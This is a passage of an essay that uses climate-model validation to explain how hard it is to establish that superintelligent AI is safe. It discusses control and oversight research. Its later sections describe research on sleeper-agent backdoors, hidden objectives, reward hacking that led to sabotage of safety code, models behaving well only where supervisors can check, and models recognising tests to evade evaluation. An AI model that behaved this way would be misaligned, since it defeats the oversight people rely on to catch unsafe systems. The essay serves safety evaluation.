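Hausfather and colleagues could reasonably excuse Hansen for misjudging future emissions, because his job was to model the atmosphere. But a developer who promises that superintelligence *will be done* safely has also promised to get the inputs right. Those inputs include a properly closed network, since an attack on a business does harm even if the system would have been harmless behind one.

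### How much record would be enough

Trials without a failure are evidence about the failure rate. By the earlier rule for the number of trials, n ≈ 3/p, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. A thousand such trials therefore support a claim that the failure rate is below 0.3%, but not a stronger claim. One failure in the thousand raises the limit to about 0.47%, and two raise it to about 0.63%.

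The trials must be independent, which is hard to achieve. If the thousand trials consist of 20 situations, each repeated with 50 small changes of wording, and the system always behaves the same way within a situation, the tester has effectively run only 20 trials and the limit is about 14%. Copies of an AI model make this worse because they share the same parameters and are likely to share the same faults. Trials must also resemble real use, and a system that can tell when it is being tested may behave differently when it is not.

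For lasting loss of control, the natural trial is one superintelligent system running in the world for a year, and no such trial has happened yet. If ten companies each ran one system for ten years without disaster, the resulting 100 system-years would put an upper limit of 3% a year on the risk from each system. For one system, that limit compounds to about 95% over a century. Even this weak result assumes that the systems stayed the same throughout the decade, but developers now replace their leading models within months.

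The climate record would also look poor if judged only by counting hits and misses. Three misses in 17 projections are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 40%, and the projections are not all independent, because several come from the same model. Climate scientists can trust their models more than this count alone would justify, because decades of measured temperatures show how far off each projection was and in which direction, and because evidence from outside the temperature record supports the physics. A trial that ends in "no catastrophe" gives far less information, because the result is the same whether the system came very close to causing one or nowhere near it.

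Researchers can learn more from each trial by recording lesser failures, such as an agent exceeding its permissions or concealing a mistake. These are common enough to measure, and a developer could predict their rate and have the prediction scored within weeks. Estimating the probability of a large failure from that rate, however, would require a model of how small failures lead to large ones, and evidence that the link still holds for systems more capable than any observed so far.

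## Testing the model outside the range of observation

A judgment about whether superintelligent AI is safe would concern systems more capable than any observed so far, so the model behind it would have to apply beyond the available evidence. Climate models also have to apply beyond the observed range, since human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C in 2025 and the High scenario ends at 3.3°C. To test their models on changes that large, climate scientists use evidence from the distant past, when the planet was far colder or hotter than at any time since thermometer records began. AI researchers have no past superintelligence to study, so they experiment on substitutes that share some of its features.

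### Why a good fit to recent decades is not enough

Two climate models can reproduce the same warming over the past century but project different amounts for the next. Aerosols offset some of the forcing from greenhouse gases, by between 0.4 and 1.7 watts per square metre in 2019. The forcing from all other human influences was about 3.8. The net forcing was therefore 3.4 if the aerosol effect was weak and 2.1 if it was strong. To reproduce the same temperature record, a model with the strong effect has to warm 1.6 times as much per watt as a model with the weak one. In a future with clean air and more carbon dioxide, it will also warm about 1.6 times as much.

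The historical record can also mislead because the oceans have not warmed evenly. Zhu (2025) explains that the historical pattern of sea-surface warming held down total warming more than the pattern that models project would, in which the eastern Pacific and the high latitudes warm more. Anyone who calculates climate sensitivity from the historical record without allowing for this may get too low a value.

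### Measuring the temperature of an ice age

About 21,000 years ago, at the Last Glacial Maximum, ice sheets covered much of North America and northern Europe. Air bubbles in Antarctic ice show that the atmosphere contained about 190 parts per million of carbon dioxide, compared with 278 in 1750.

Scientists estimate temperatures from before instrumental records using proxies, natural materials whose chemistry depends on temperature. They drill into the seabed and analyse the remains of organisms that lived near the sea surface. Some plankton build more magnesium into their shells in warmer water. Certain algae change the structure of their fats as the temperature changes, and some microbes change the structure of their cell membranes.

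Each proxy has its own errors. Salinity and acidity also affect the magnesium in shells. The algal fats stop registering further warming at around 28°C or 29°C, and the microbes may have lived well below the surface. The drilling sites are unevenly spread, and scientists must convert sea temperatures into a global average that includes the land. Estimates of the global cooling once ranged from 1.7°C to 8.0°C, which allowed a climate sensitivity from 1°C to 6°C.

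A 2020 reconstruction narrowed the estimate of the cooling to 6.1°C, with a 95% range of 5.7°C to 6.5°C. It agreed with proxies that the researchers had held back, and with separate evidence from ice cores and caves. But the researchers used climate simulations to fill the gaps between drilling sites, so their estimate is not fully independent of the models it helps to test.

To pass the test, a climate model has to produce roughly this much cooling when modellers give it the greenhouse gases, ice sheets and orbit of the time.

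### CESM2 and the ice age

*High Climate Sensitivity in the Community Earth System Model Version 2 (CESM2)* (Gettelman and colleagues, 2019) reports that CESM2, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research, has a climate sensitivity of 5.3°C. The paper attributes part of the increase over the previous version, CESM1, to changes that modellers made to match twentieth-century temperatures. CESM2 matched observations of the present climate very well, and *Characteristics of future warmer base states in CESM2* finds that all the versions it compares simulate past warming credibly. The historical record therefore gave little reason to distrust the newer model.

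The ice age did. Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model*, found that CESM2 cooled the planet by more than 11°C. Zhu, in *Update on the simulation of the Last Glacial Maximum using CESM2*, gives 11.3°C for CESM2 and 6.8°C for CESM1, along with the forcing and λ, the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming. The formula ΔT = F/λ roughly reproduces both results:

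CESM1: 6.0/0.88 = 6.8°C

CESM2: 5.2/0.48 = 10.8°C

CESM2 cooled much more than CESM1 even though its forcing was weaker, so the error lay in its response to the forcing. Its λ was 0.40 lower. Changes in how much sunlight clouds reflect reduced λ by 0.76 in CESM2 and by 0.35 in CESM1, and that difference of 0.41 accounts for the whole gap. When Zhu compared the two models under quadrupled carbon dioxide, the cloud effect again differed by about 0.4. The cloud response that made CESM2's simulated ice age too cold would therefore also make it project too much future warming.

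Zhu's team then put the old cloud rules back into CESM2, one group at a time.

| Cloud rules | Ice-age cooling (°C) | Climate sensitivity (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| All new | 9.0 | 6.1 |
| Old rule for how ice particles form | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| Old rules for the growth of droplets and ice particles | 6.3 | 4.3 |
| Old rules for turbulence and shallow clouds | 8.9 | 6.2 |
| All old | 6.5 | 3.7 |

These runs used a coarser grid and lasted only 100 years, and the two coldest were still cooling when they ended. Even so, they narrowed the fault to the rules for small particles inside clouds.

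The new rules had better physics and gave more realistic clouds over the Southern Ocean, so going back to the old ones was unattractive. The team found that the code still capped the number of ice particles in a cloud. The cap had been designed for an earlier ice-formation rule, and nobody had updated it. The team removed it, which took one line of code, and had the model recalculate these cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600. With both changes, climate sensitivity fell to about 4°C, the simulated ice age became acceptably realistic, and the model still reproduced twentieth-century warming.

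Zhu and colleagues concluded that projections from CESM2, and from other models with a similarly high sensitivity, probably show too much warming, which is a reason to give those models less weight. It is harder to say what the right sensitivity is. Combining the reconstructed cooling of 6.1°C with CESM1's forcing of 6.0 gives

3.93 × 6.1/6.0 = 4.0°C

for doubled carbon dioxide. The 2020 reconstruction, which also counted the effect of airborne dust, arrived at 3.4°C. Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Last Glacial Maximum pattern effects reduce climate sensitivity estimates*, got 2.4°C. They argue that ice sheets concentrated the cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify it, so the planet responded more strongly to ice-age conditions than it does to carbon dioxide today. A past climate is itself a substitute for the future, and researchers have to correct for the differences.

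### A hotter world

Ice ages were colder than today, but climate projections are for a warmer world, so modellers also simulate past warm periods. Lunt (2025) puts the early Eocene, around 50 million years ago, at 10°C to 17°C warmer than pre-industrial times, with about 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The evidence is less direct than for the ice age because no ice survives from the Eocene, so even the carbon dioxide figure depends on rock chemistry and fossil plants.

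In the full CESM2 simulation, the planet was at least 6°C warmer than the geological evidence allows, according to UCAR's *Simulation of past climate shows recent models may be too sensitive* (2020). Tropical land passed 55°C, too hot for photosynthesis, in places where fossils show that rainforests grew, and that contradiction does not depend on precise temperature estimates. A calculation with a fixed climate sensitivity would have missed the problem. Going from 278 to 1,500 parts per million of carbon dioxide is 2.43 doublings, and at 5.3°C each they give 12.9°C of warming, comfortably within the range the evidence allows. CESM1.2, a late version of the older model, did much better. *Simulation of Eocene extreme warmth and high climate sensitivity through cloud feedbacks*, by Zhu, Poulsen and Tierney, reports a simulation that captured both the heat and the small temperature difference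 between the tropics and the poles, which earlier models had managed only after substantial changes to their physics.

The Eocene was also a fresh test for the repaired CESM2, since the team had already used the ice age to repair it. *Simulation of the Eocene hothouse climate using CESM2* (Zhu, 2023) reports that the repaired model did better than the original but still failed. Under realistic Eocene conditions, the original model went into runaway warming. Zhu first suspected the radiation code, whose tables of pre-calculated values did not cover such hot conditions, but new code with much wider tables didn't help. A more likely cause was the turbulence rule, which seemed to dry out low clouds too strongly as the planet warmed. Adjusting it stabilised the Eocene simulation and lowered the climate sensitivity again. This was work in progress, and the Eocene could no longer serve as an independent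 test of a model adjusted using it. Modellers have only a few well-documented past climates for such tests.

### Climate models that learn from data

CESM2 failed these tests even though it consists mostly of physical laws. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight climate models that learn much or all of their behaviour from data. The rules called for training the models only on a reconstruction of the weather from 1979 to 2014. Each model then simulated the atmosphere up to 2024, given the observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice. The organisers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because it rises so steadily that a learned model can use it to identify the date and reproduce the timing of past events, such as strong El Niños, without representing their causes.

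Most of the learned models matched the average climate more closely than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model, though they had the advantage of training on the data that Henn and colleagues used to judge them. Errors tended to grow in 2015–2024, the decade held back for testing. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 underestimated that decade's extra warming more than the other models did.

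The organisers then warmed every sea by 2°C in one run and by 4°C in another. In physics-based models, this makes the land warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM, which combines learned parts with conventional equations of motion, roughly reproduced this, as did DLESyM. Two versions of ArchesWeather warmed the land, but not more than the sea. ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle-1.3 and MD-1.5 cooled the land, which is implausible.

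There are no observations of a world with seas 4°C warmer, so the models could be judged only against other models. DLESyM may have had an advantage, because its developers fill in sea temperatures over land and so warmed those values too, and because its training data ran into 2016. Still, the three models that cooled the land had also fallen furthest short in the test decade. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that errors slightly outside the training range can warn of failure far outside it.

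In *Strategic Governance of AI Models in Earth Science*, a white paper without peer review, Kelp, Arzani and colleagues (2026) explain why a model's accuracy within the range of observation can mislead. A model may predict ozone pollution well by using its correlation with temperature, then fail when wildfire smoke changes that correlation. In *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) write that learning the climate's response to new conditions from observations alone looks infeasible. They propose that AI climate models should at least take drivers such as greenhouse gases as explicit inputs that users can vary independently, and that developers should test the models well outside their training range. A model that forecast AI safety from past systems would also need explicit inputs for the drivers of safety and a test case far outside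 its training range, as the Eocene is for climate models.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

People who supervise a superintelligent system will be unable to check much of its work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI created a small version of this problem by having a weak language model supervise a stronger one. They trained the weak model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. Then they trained the strong model on those labels. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

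(student − supervisor)/(ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that reaches 84% has recovered 80% of the gap.

The student models usually outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about 25% of the performance gap between its supervisor and a GPT-4 trained on correct answers. Adding a term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. Ordinary training recovered only about 10% of the gap on predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to real safety training.

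Later theory helps to explain the gain. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

where all three are average squared differences. If the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the student's error is at most 0.20. The proof assumes, among other things, that the student can represent the correct answer and picks whichever function available to it fits the labels best.

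That assumption leaves out a student that behaves well only where the supervisor can check. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this behaviour in models trained towards conflicting goals. They found students that met the supervisor's standard on questions the supervisor understood but fell short on questions that only the student understood. The problem grew with the gap in ability between student and supervisor.

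Burns and colleagues also pointed out two differences between their experiments and supervising a superintelligent system. GPT-4 had already been trained on a great deal of human text about the tasks, so the weak labels only had to draw out knowledge from that text. People may have to supervise a superintelligent system on subjects that no human has written about. Human errors may also be easier for such a system to predict than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4, so it could learn to imitate them instead of giving the right answer.

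### Oversight as the gap grows

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. One of the researchers, Max Tegmark, is president of the institute behind the superintelligence statement. The researchers set language models against each other in four games. In one, a model hides a security hole in a program and a second model tries to find it. In another, two models debate in front of a judge, and one of them has to defend a wrong answer.

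They describe ability with Elo scores, a system that comes from chess. If two players' scores differ by Δ, the stronger one should win with probability

1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

which is 91% for a gap of 400. For each game, Engels and colleagues fitted a line that relates a model's skill in the game to its general ability, with a flat stretch at the bottom where models are hopeless and another at the top where they can't improve.

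The researchers then used the fitted lines to study a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next once it is trusted itself. Over a total gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, a game of hidden identities, 10.0% in the search for security holes and 9.4% in a war game. The rates were lower for stronger systems. Adding steps makes each one easier but also adds points where the chain can fail. If each of ten steps succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 60% of the time.

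A table of superintelligence scenarios lacks this kind of equation, which takes a driver and returns a probability of failure. Even the best of these results is far from p = 10%, let alone anything stricter. But the probabilities apply only to the games, in which the overseers could not read the other model's internal workings, shut it down or bring in other evidence. Real oversight could do better with those options, or worse, since the stronger models were only playing a role and the measure of general ability came from people's votes on chatbot answers. Nobody knows where superintelligence would fall on that scale, or whether the lines stay straight that far.

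### Models with deliberate flaws

Researchers can test safety methods on a system they have made dangerous in a known way, instead of making a system stronger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. The hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that exposed bad behaviour sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the flaw harder to find.

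The same year, colleagues at Anthropic reported that a simple detector reading the models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. It scored above 99%, where guessing would score 50%. It is unclear how well this would work on a flaw that arose by itself, because training a model to respond to one specific trigger may make the flaw unusually easy to detect.

A test is more informative if the investigators don't know what they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to exploit known errors in the automatic scorers that developers use. Three teams found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could talk to the model but had no access to its parameters or training data, did not. *AuditBench* (2026) extended the approach to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and found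 that success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. This makes it harder to rely on such audits to judge a superintelligent system safe, because nobody would choose how a real flaw got into it.

Some recent flaws are less artificial. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks during training. The model then tried to sabotage safety research code in about 12% of tests, although nobody had trained it to do anything worse than cheat. The researchers had first trained it on documents describing ways to cheat, so the case was not wholly natural, but the sabotage was unplanned. This is the most useful kind of evidence here, because the experiment could reveal behaviour the researchers had not built in.

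### Superhuman Go programs

Programs already play the board game Go at a superhuman level, so researchers don't need to imitate that ability. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against KataGo, one of the strongest programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though amateurs can beat the attacker.

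The attacking program beat the Go program KataGo by luring it into surrounding a group of the attacker's stones with a large ring, then surrounding the ring. KataGo did not defend the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games with it, without a computer's help during play. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but hardly any of them included a position like this.

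In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the weakness in three ways. Some defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained attackers. The new attackers won 91% of games against a version trained on examples of the trick, 81% against one trained through repeated rounds of attack and defence, and 78% against one with a different kind of neural network. Most of the successful attacks were still variations on the ring.

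The Go results show that superhuman average performance can coexist with a simple, lasting flaw, even in a game with fixed rules and a clear winner. Testing against any number of ordinary opponents would have missed it. The results are less informative about control, because KataGo's losses were failures of ability, whereas the worst harms might come from a system that competently pursues the wrong goal. KataGo also has no goals outside the game, and it could not recognise that it was being tested and change its play in response.

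### When the system can recognise a test

Carbon dioxide absorbs the same infrared radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. Climate scientists can misread the evidence of an ice age, but their methods did not affect the ice age itself. A language model's training data included descriptions of AI tests, and the wording of a test is part of the model's input, so the test can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure.

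In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness with 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) found evidence that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information, and the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But covert actions became less common when they altered the model's written reasoning to show more awareness of being tested, and more common when they altered it to show less. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from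 better recognition of tests.

Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of transcripts from the company's automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some tests. In February 2026, Anthropic described early trials of Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. The model expressed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

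The effect on a passed test is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a system recognises a share a of the trials as tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest it fails at the same rate as in real use. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the real failure rate is no longer 3/n but about

3/(n(1 − a))

For 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1% if the system recognises none of them, 1% if it recognises 90%, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises all of them, passing any number of trials gives no evidence about real use.

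The share that matters may also be higher than the average. To find out whether a system would seize control of a company's servers, a tester has to stage an opportunity to do so, which is easier to recognize as a test than a request to fix a spreadsheet. On the other hand, a system that suspects a test may behave the same way anyway, and one that often mistakes real use for a test would behave well in real use too. The measurements so far don't give testers a reliable value of a for a particular trial, so they can't simply correct the result.

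### What AI experiments can do that past climates cannot

The comparison so far may be unfair to AI research, because AI researchers can experiment on the system itself. Climate scientists cannot rerun the Last Glacial Maximum with more carbon dioxide or smaller ice sheets, and Zhu's team could replace the cloud rules one at a time only in a model of the atmosphere. AI researchers can copy a system exactly, return it to the same starting point a thousand times, change one word of its instructions and compare the results. They can also examine its internal activity while it acts, which is how Anthropic could test the effect of evaluation awareness.

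AI researchers can also create new tests by planting a new flaw or training a new attacker, whereas climate modellers who have tuned a model to the Eocene can't obtain another Eocene. Each new generation of AI systems provides a further out-of-range test. Researchers could fit a model of some measurable failure, such as exceeding permissions, to older systems, publish its prediction for the next system, and compare that prediction with the system's behaviour before release. If the predictions started to fail after small increases in capability, that would be a warning like the one in the AIMIP test decade. Predictions that held for several generations would be better evidence than any single substitute experiment described here.

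This is a strong argument for doing more of these experiments, and it answers the complaint that nothing about future systems can be tested. But repeating an experiment makes the result more precise only for the system tested, and does not make that system more like a superintelligent one. Researchers can narrow the difference step by step only while each new system is too weak to defeat the people testing it, because the first real test of a stronger system may not be repeatable.

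Past climates also offer an advantage that is hard to match in controlled experiments. The ice age included every process that affected the real planet's temperature, whether or not modellers knew about it, so simulating it could expose a forgotten cap on ice particles in a climate model that nobody was looking for. An AI system studied in place of superintelligence includes only the flaws that researchers plant, any that emerge in training, and whatever the system does at its present level of ability. Repeating the experiment cannot reveal a failure that begins only at a higher level.

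## Combining the evidence and stating confidence

Climate scientists also have no single test that settles how far the planet will warm. Cloud measurements, thermometer records and evidence from ice ages each leave a wide range of possible values for climate sensitivity, the warming caused by doubling carbon dioxide. A US panel put it at 1.5°C to 4.5°C in 1979, and the IPCC gave the same range in 2013. The range narrowed only after researchers worked out how to combine the evidence, and how much to discount it where two sources might be wrong for the same reason. AI researchers would have to do both to reach a conclusion about superintelligence.

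### Three lines of evidence on climate sensitivity

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (Sherwood, Webb and colleagues, 2020), written by 25 researchers, is the most influential attempt to combine the evidence. It draws on the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past.

The feedback estimates came from satellite records of how clouds, water vapour and ice respond when the surface warms for a season or a year, and from fine-scale simulations of clouds. Adding up the feedbacks gave 1.30 for λ, the extra heat lost to space per degree of warming, with a standard deviation of 0.44. If doubled carbon dioxide traps 4.0 watts per square metre, the sensitivity is 4.0/1.30, or about 3.1°C.

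The historical record is harder to interpret, because aerosols hid some of the warming and the oceans warmed unevenly. In *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity*, Marvel and Webb (2025) show that without a correction for the uneven warming, the most likely λ is 1.53, which implies a sensitivity of about 2.6°C. With the correction that Sherwood and colleagues used, λ is about 1.0 and the sensitivity is about 4.0°C.

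For past climates, the assessment used the last ice age and a warm period about three million years ago. Their uncertainties are largely different. The carbon dioxide level during the ice age is well known, but nobody knows exactly how much sunlight the ice sheets reflected. The ice sheets matter less in the warm period, but scientists have to estimate its carbon dioxide level indirectly.

Sherwood and colleagues combined the evidence with Bayes's rule, a formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. In simplified form:

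p(S | all evidence) ∝ p(S | feedbacks) × p(history | S) × p(past climates | S)

Here S is the climate sensitivity and ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor is the probability of each value of S given the feedback evidence and a starting assumption, called a prior. The other two factors measure how well each value would explain the observed warming and the past climates. Because the factors multiply, a value that explains several things badly becomes very improbable. For example, Sherwood and colleagues judged that a sensitivity of 1°C explains the ice age about a tenth as well as the best-fitting value, and the warm period about a fifth as well. Multiplied together, these count against 1°C by about fifty to one.

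The calculation gave a 66% chance that the sensitivity is between 2.6°C and 3.9°C, and a 90% chance that it is between 2.3°C and 4.7°C. The historical record was the strongest evidence against low values, and the ice age was the strongest evidence against high ones. A critic who thinks the true value is below 1.5°C would have to be right on three points: that clouds dampen warming, that aerosols have caused almost no cooling, and that past temperatures changed less than the geological evidence indicates.

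### How much depends on the assumptions

Sherwood and colleagues repeated the calculation with different starting assumptions and with parts of the evidence removed.

| Calculation | 66% range (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.6–3.9 | 2.3–4.7 |
| Every sensitivity up to 20°C equally likely at the start | 2.8–4.5 | 2.4–5.7 |
| No feedback evidence | 2.4–4.1 | 2.0–5.2 |
| No historical record | 2.3–3.7 | 2.0–4.6 |
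| No ice age | 2.6–4.1 | 2.3–5.1 |
| No past climates at all | 2.6–4.6 | 2.2–6.4 |
| No feedback evidence, and every sensitivity equally likely at the start | 2.8–5.2 | 2.3–6.9 |

The bottom of the 90% range barely moves, while the top moves by more than two degrees. The evidence against a low sensitivity would therefore still be strong if any one part of it were removed, but the upper limit still depends partly on the researchers' initial assumptions.

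Multiplying the factors also assumes that their errors are unrelated. Sherwood and colleagues give the example of a thermometer that is typically wrong by 2°C. If a second instrument of a different type gives the same reading, the typical error of the two together falls to 1.4°C, but if someone reads the same thermometer twice, the error is still 2°C.

They therefore looked for errors that could affect more than one line of evidence. Climate models were an obvious candidate because modellers may have tuned them to the historical record. Using feedback estimates from those models would count the record twice, so the researchers relied as far as possible on other feedback evidence. Some shared errors were harmless because they push the estimates in opposite directions. For instance, misjudging how strongly airborne particles cool the planet would tend to make the historical estimate too low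 and the ice-age estimate too high, or the reverse.

The uneven warming of the oceans was more serious. If it is a lasting response to carbon dioxide that models have missed, both the feedback evidence and the historical evidence lead to too high an estimate of sensitivity. Using only those two lines of evidence, the researchers got a 90% range of 2.2°C to 6.9°C if the errors were independent and 2.1°C to 7.4°C if both lines shared this error. The difference is small because each line's own errors are much larger than the shared one.

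Researchers who agree on the formula must still judge what to put into it. Marvel and Webb calculated the sensitivity from the ice age alone, using two published sets of estimates for the cooling and the forcing. One set gave 1.2°C to 3.7°C and the other 2.6°C to 4.7°C. They also describe a "Twin Peaks" problem. When two lines of evidence barely overlap, multiplying them leaves only the narrow strip where they do, so greater conflict makes the answer look more precise. Sometimes that precision is justified, but the conflict may also mean that the two lines are measuring different things.

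### Likelihood and confidence in the IPCC's reports

The IPCC uses two scales to express uncertainty. Its likelihood terms stand for probabilities. As the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* and its other reports use them, the main ones are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not | above 50% |

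Confidence in a finding, rated from very low to very high, is a judgement based on the amount, quality and consistency of the evidence. A gambler could have very high confidence that a tested coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but low confidence that one unknown football team has a 50% chance of beating another.

In 2021 the IPCC gave a likely range for climate sensitivity of 2.5°C to 4°C, with high confidence. For the very likely range of 2°C to 5°C, it had high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper limit. Marvel and Webb explain that this was largely because not all the lines of evidence supported the same upper limit. Sherwood and colleagues had let strong evidence on one line make up for weak evidence on another, but the IPCC was more cautious at the upper end, where results had also changed the most in the sensitivity tests.

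The two similar results do not independently confirm each other, because the IPCC relied on the 2020 assessment and Forster worked on both. New evidence has since appeared, including *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026). Whoever writes the next assessment will have to decide how much it adds to the existing satellite evidence.

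### Models that warmed too much

The spread in climate sensitivity among models grew while the evidence was narrowing the range. According to Sherwood and colleagues, sensitivity ran from 2.1°C to 4.7°C in the CMIP5 models and from 1.8°C to 5.6°C in CMIP6. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* likewise finds no systematic convergence among models.

The IPCC had usually averaged the models, treating each as equally valid, an approach critics call "model democracy". Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022) on "hot models" explains why this no longer worked. The models had never been independent, but their average had been reasonable because their range happened to match the other evidence. In CMIP6, 18% of the models had a climate sensitivity above 5°C. Several of these reproduced past temperatures poorly, and CESM2 simulated an ice age that was far too cold. According to Skeptical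 Science, the CMIP6 average shows about 25% more warming than was observed over the past 55 years.

The 2021 IPCC report therefore included what it called assessed warming projections. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming, and combined them with an emulator tuned to the assessed climate sensitivity. Depending on the scenario, this lowered the projected temperature in 2100 by 0.2°C to 0.7°C compared with the unweighted average of the models.

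The IPCC still included the hot models in its maps of a world at 1.5°C, 2°C or 4°C of warming (RealClimate, 2021). A model that reaches 2°C too early may still show reasonably well where rain will fall at 2°C. Hot models are also useful for studying unlikely but severe outcomes.

Other researchers could not easily copy the method, because the IPCC published its assessed projections only for global temperature and sea level. *Climate simulations (2022)*, a comment in Nature, urged researchers to weight models as the IPCC had. Carbon Brief describes a simple version for studies that need local detail, in which researchers drop any model whose short-term response to rising carbon dioxide is outside the IPCC's likely range. This removes about 40% of the CMIP6 models and roughly reproduces the IPCC's global projections.

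Climate scientists could overrule a majority of models, or a large minority, because they had evidence from outside the models, such as the climate of an ice age. A panel faced with ten models of AI catastrophe would have no such evidence to check them against, so it would have to average them or choose among them by judgement.

### When two tests share an error

If a safe AI system always passes a test and an unsafe one passes a fifth of the time, a pass favours safety by five to one. If the system also passes a second, equally good test whose errors are independent of the first's, the two results favour safety by twenty-five to one, because an unsafe system would pass both only one time in twenty-five. But if every unsafe system that passes the first test also passes the second, an unsafe system passes both a fifth of the time, and the two results together still favour safety by only five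 to one.

For someone who started at even odds, two passes reduce the chance that the system is unsafe to 1 in 26 (3.8%) if the tests are independent, but only to 1 in 6 (16.7%) if their errors are fully shared. If the permitted probability is 10%, the system is acceptable in the first case but not in the second.

Real tests usually share some errors but not all. If one unsafe system in ten has a flaw that gets it through every test of this kind, and the rest pass each test independently one time in nine, a single pass still multiplies the odds that a system is safe by five. Two passes multiply the original odds by only nine, and no number of passes can multiply them by more than ten.

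This can happen with AI systems in several ways. A system that recognises tests and behaves well in them could pass every behavioural test for that reason, however different the tests look. One company may train the system, choose the tests and decide what counts as a pass, so the tests are likely to miss any danger that its staff overlooked in training. Developers train their models on much of the same public text and borrow each other's methods, so a second company's tests may have the same gap.

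AI graders can also make lines of evidence less independent. Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so developers use language models to look for bad behaviour in them. A grader that learned from data similar to the tested system's may accept that system's plausible mistakes. If both come from the same developer, the grader may also have learned the same idea of a good answer. Adding two more such graders would therefore provide less independent evidence than adding two instruments of a different type.

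Sarma and colleagues want organizations outside the leading AI companies to evaluate AI capabilities continually, using secret test questions that developers can't train on. That would help with conflicts of interest and leaked answers. However, an outside tester who uses the developer's scenarios and grader will miss whatever those scenarios and that grader miss, even if the company has no influence over the result.

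Methods that work differently are more promising. A detector that reads a model's internal activity doesn't depend on what the model reveals in its answers, so it is less likely to fail for the same reason as a behavioural test. Researchers could also measure how often two methods miss the same flaws, using models with planted flaws like those in AuditBench. If each method misses 20% of the flaws and their errors are independent, about 4% should escape both. If 15% escape both, the methods mostly share the same weakness. This would give testers something like Sherwood and colleagues' calculation for the oceans, although only for the kinds of flaw that people had thought to plant.

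Even specialists can easily get the arithmetic of combining evidence wrong. Cooke and Wielicki (2018), in *Probabilistic reasoning about measurements of equilibrium climate sensitivity*, warn that common rules of thumb easily mislead, particularly when sources conflict. A panel that only counted the safety tests an AI system had passed would be using one of the worst of these rules.

### Expert judgement about superintelligence

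Researchers have very little evidence to put into Bayes's rule when estimating the chance of a lasting loss of control. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that an estimate based on deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but it would describe present technology rather than the systems people worry about. Lohn (2026) also finds little empirical evidence on AI catastrophe in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, and accepts that the subjective views of experts may be the best evidence available.

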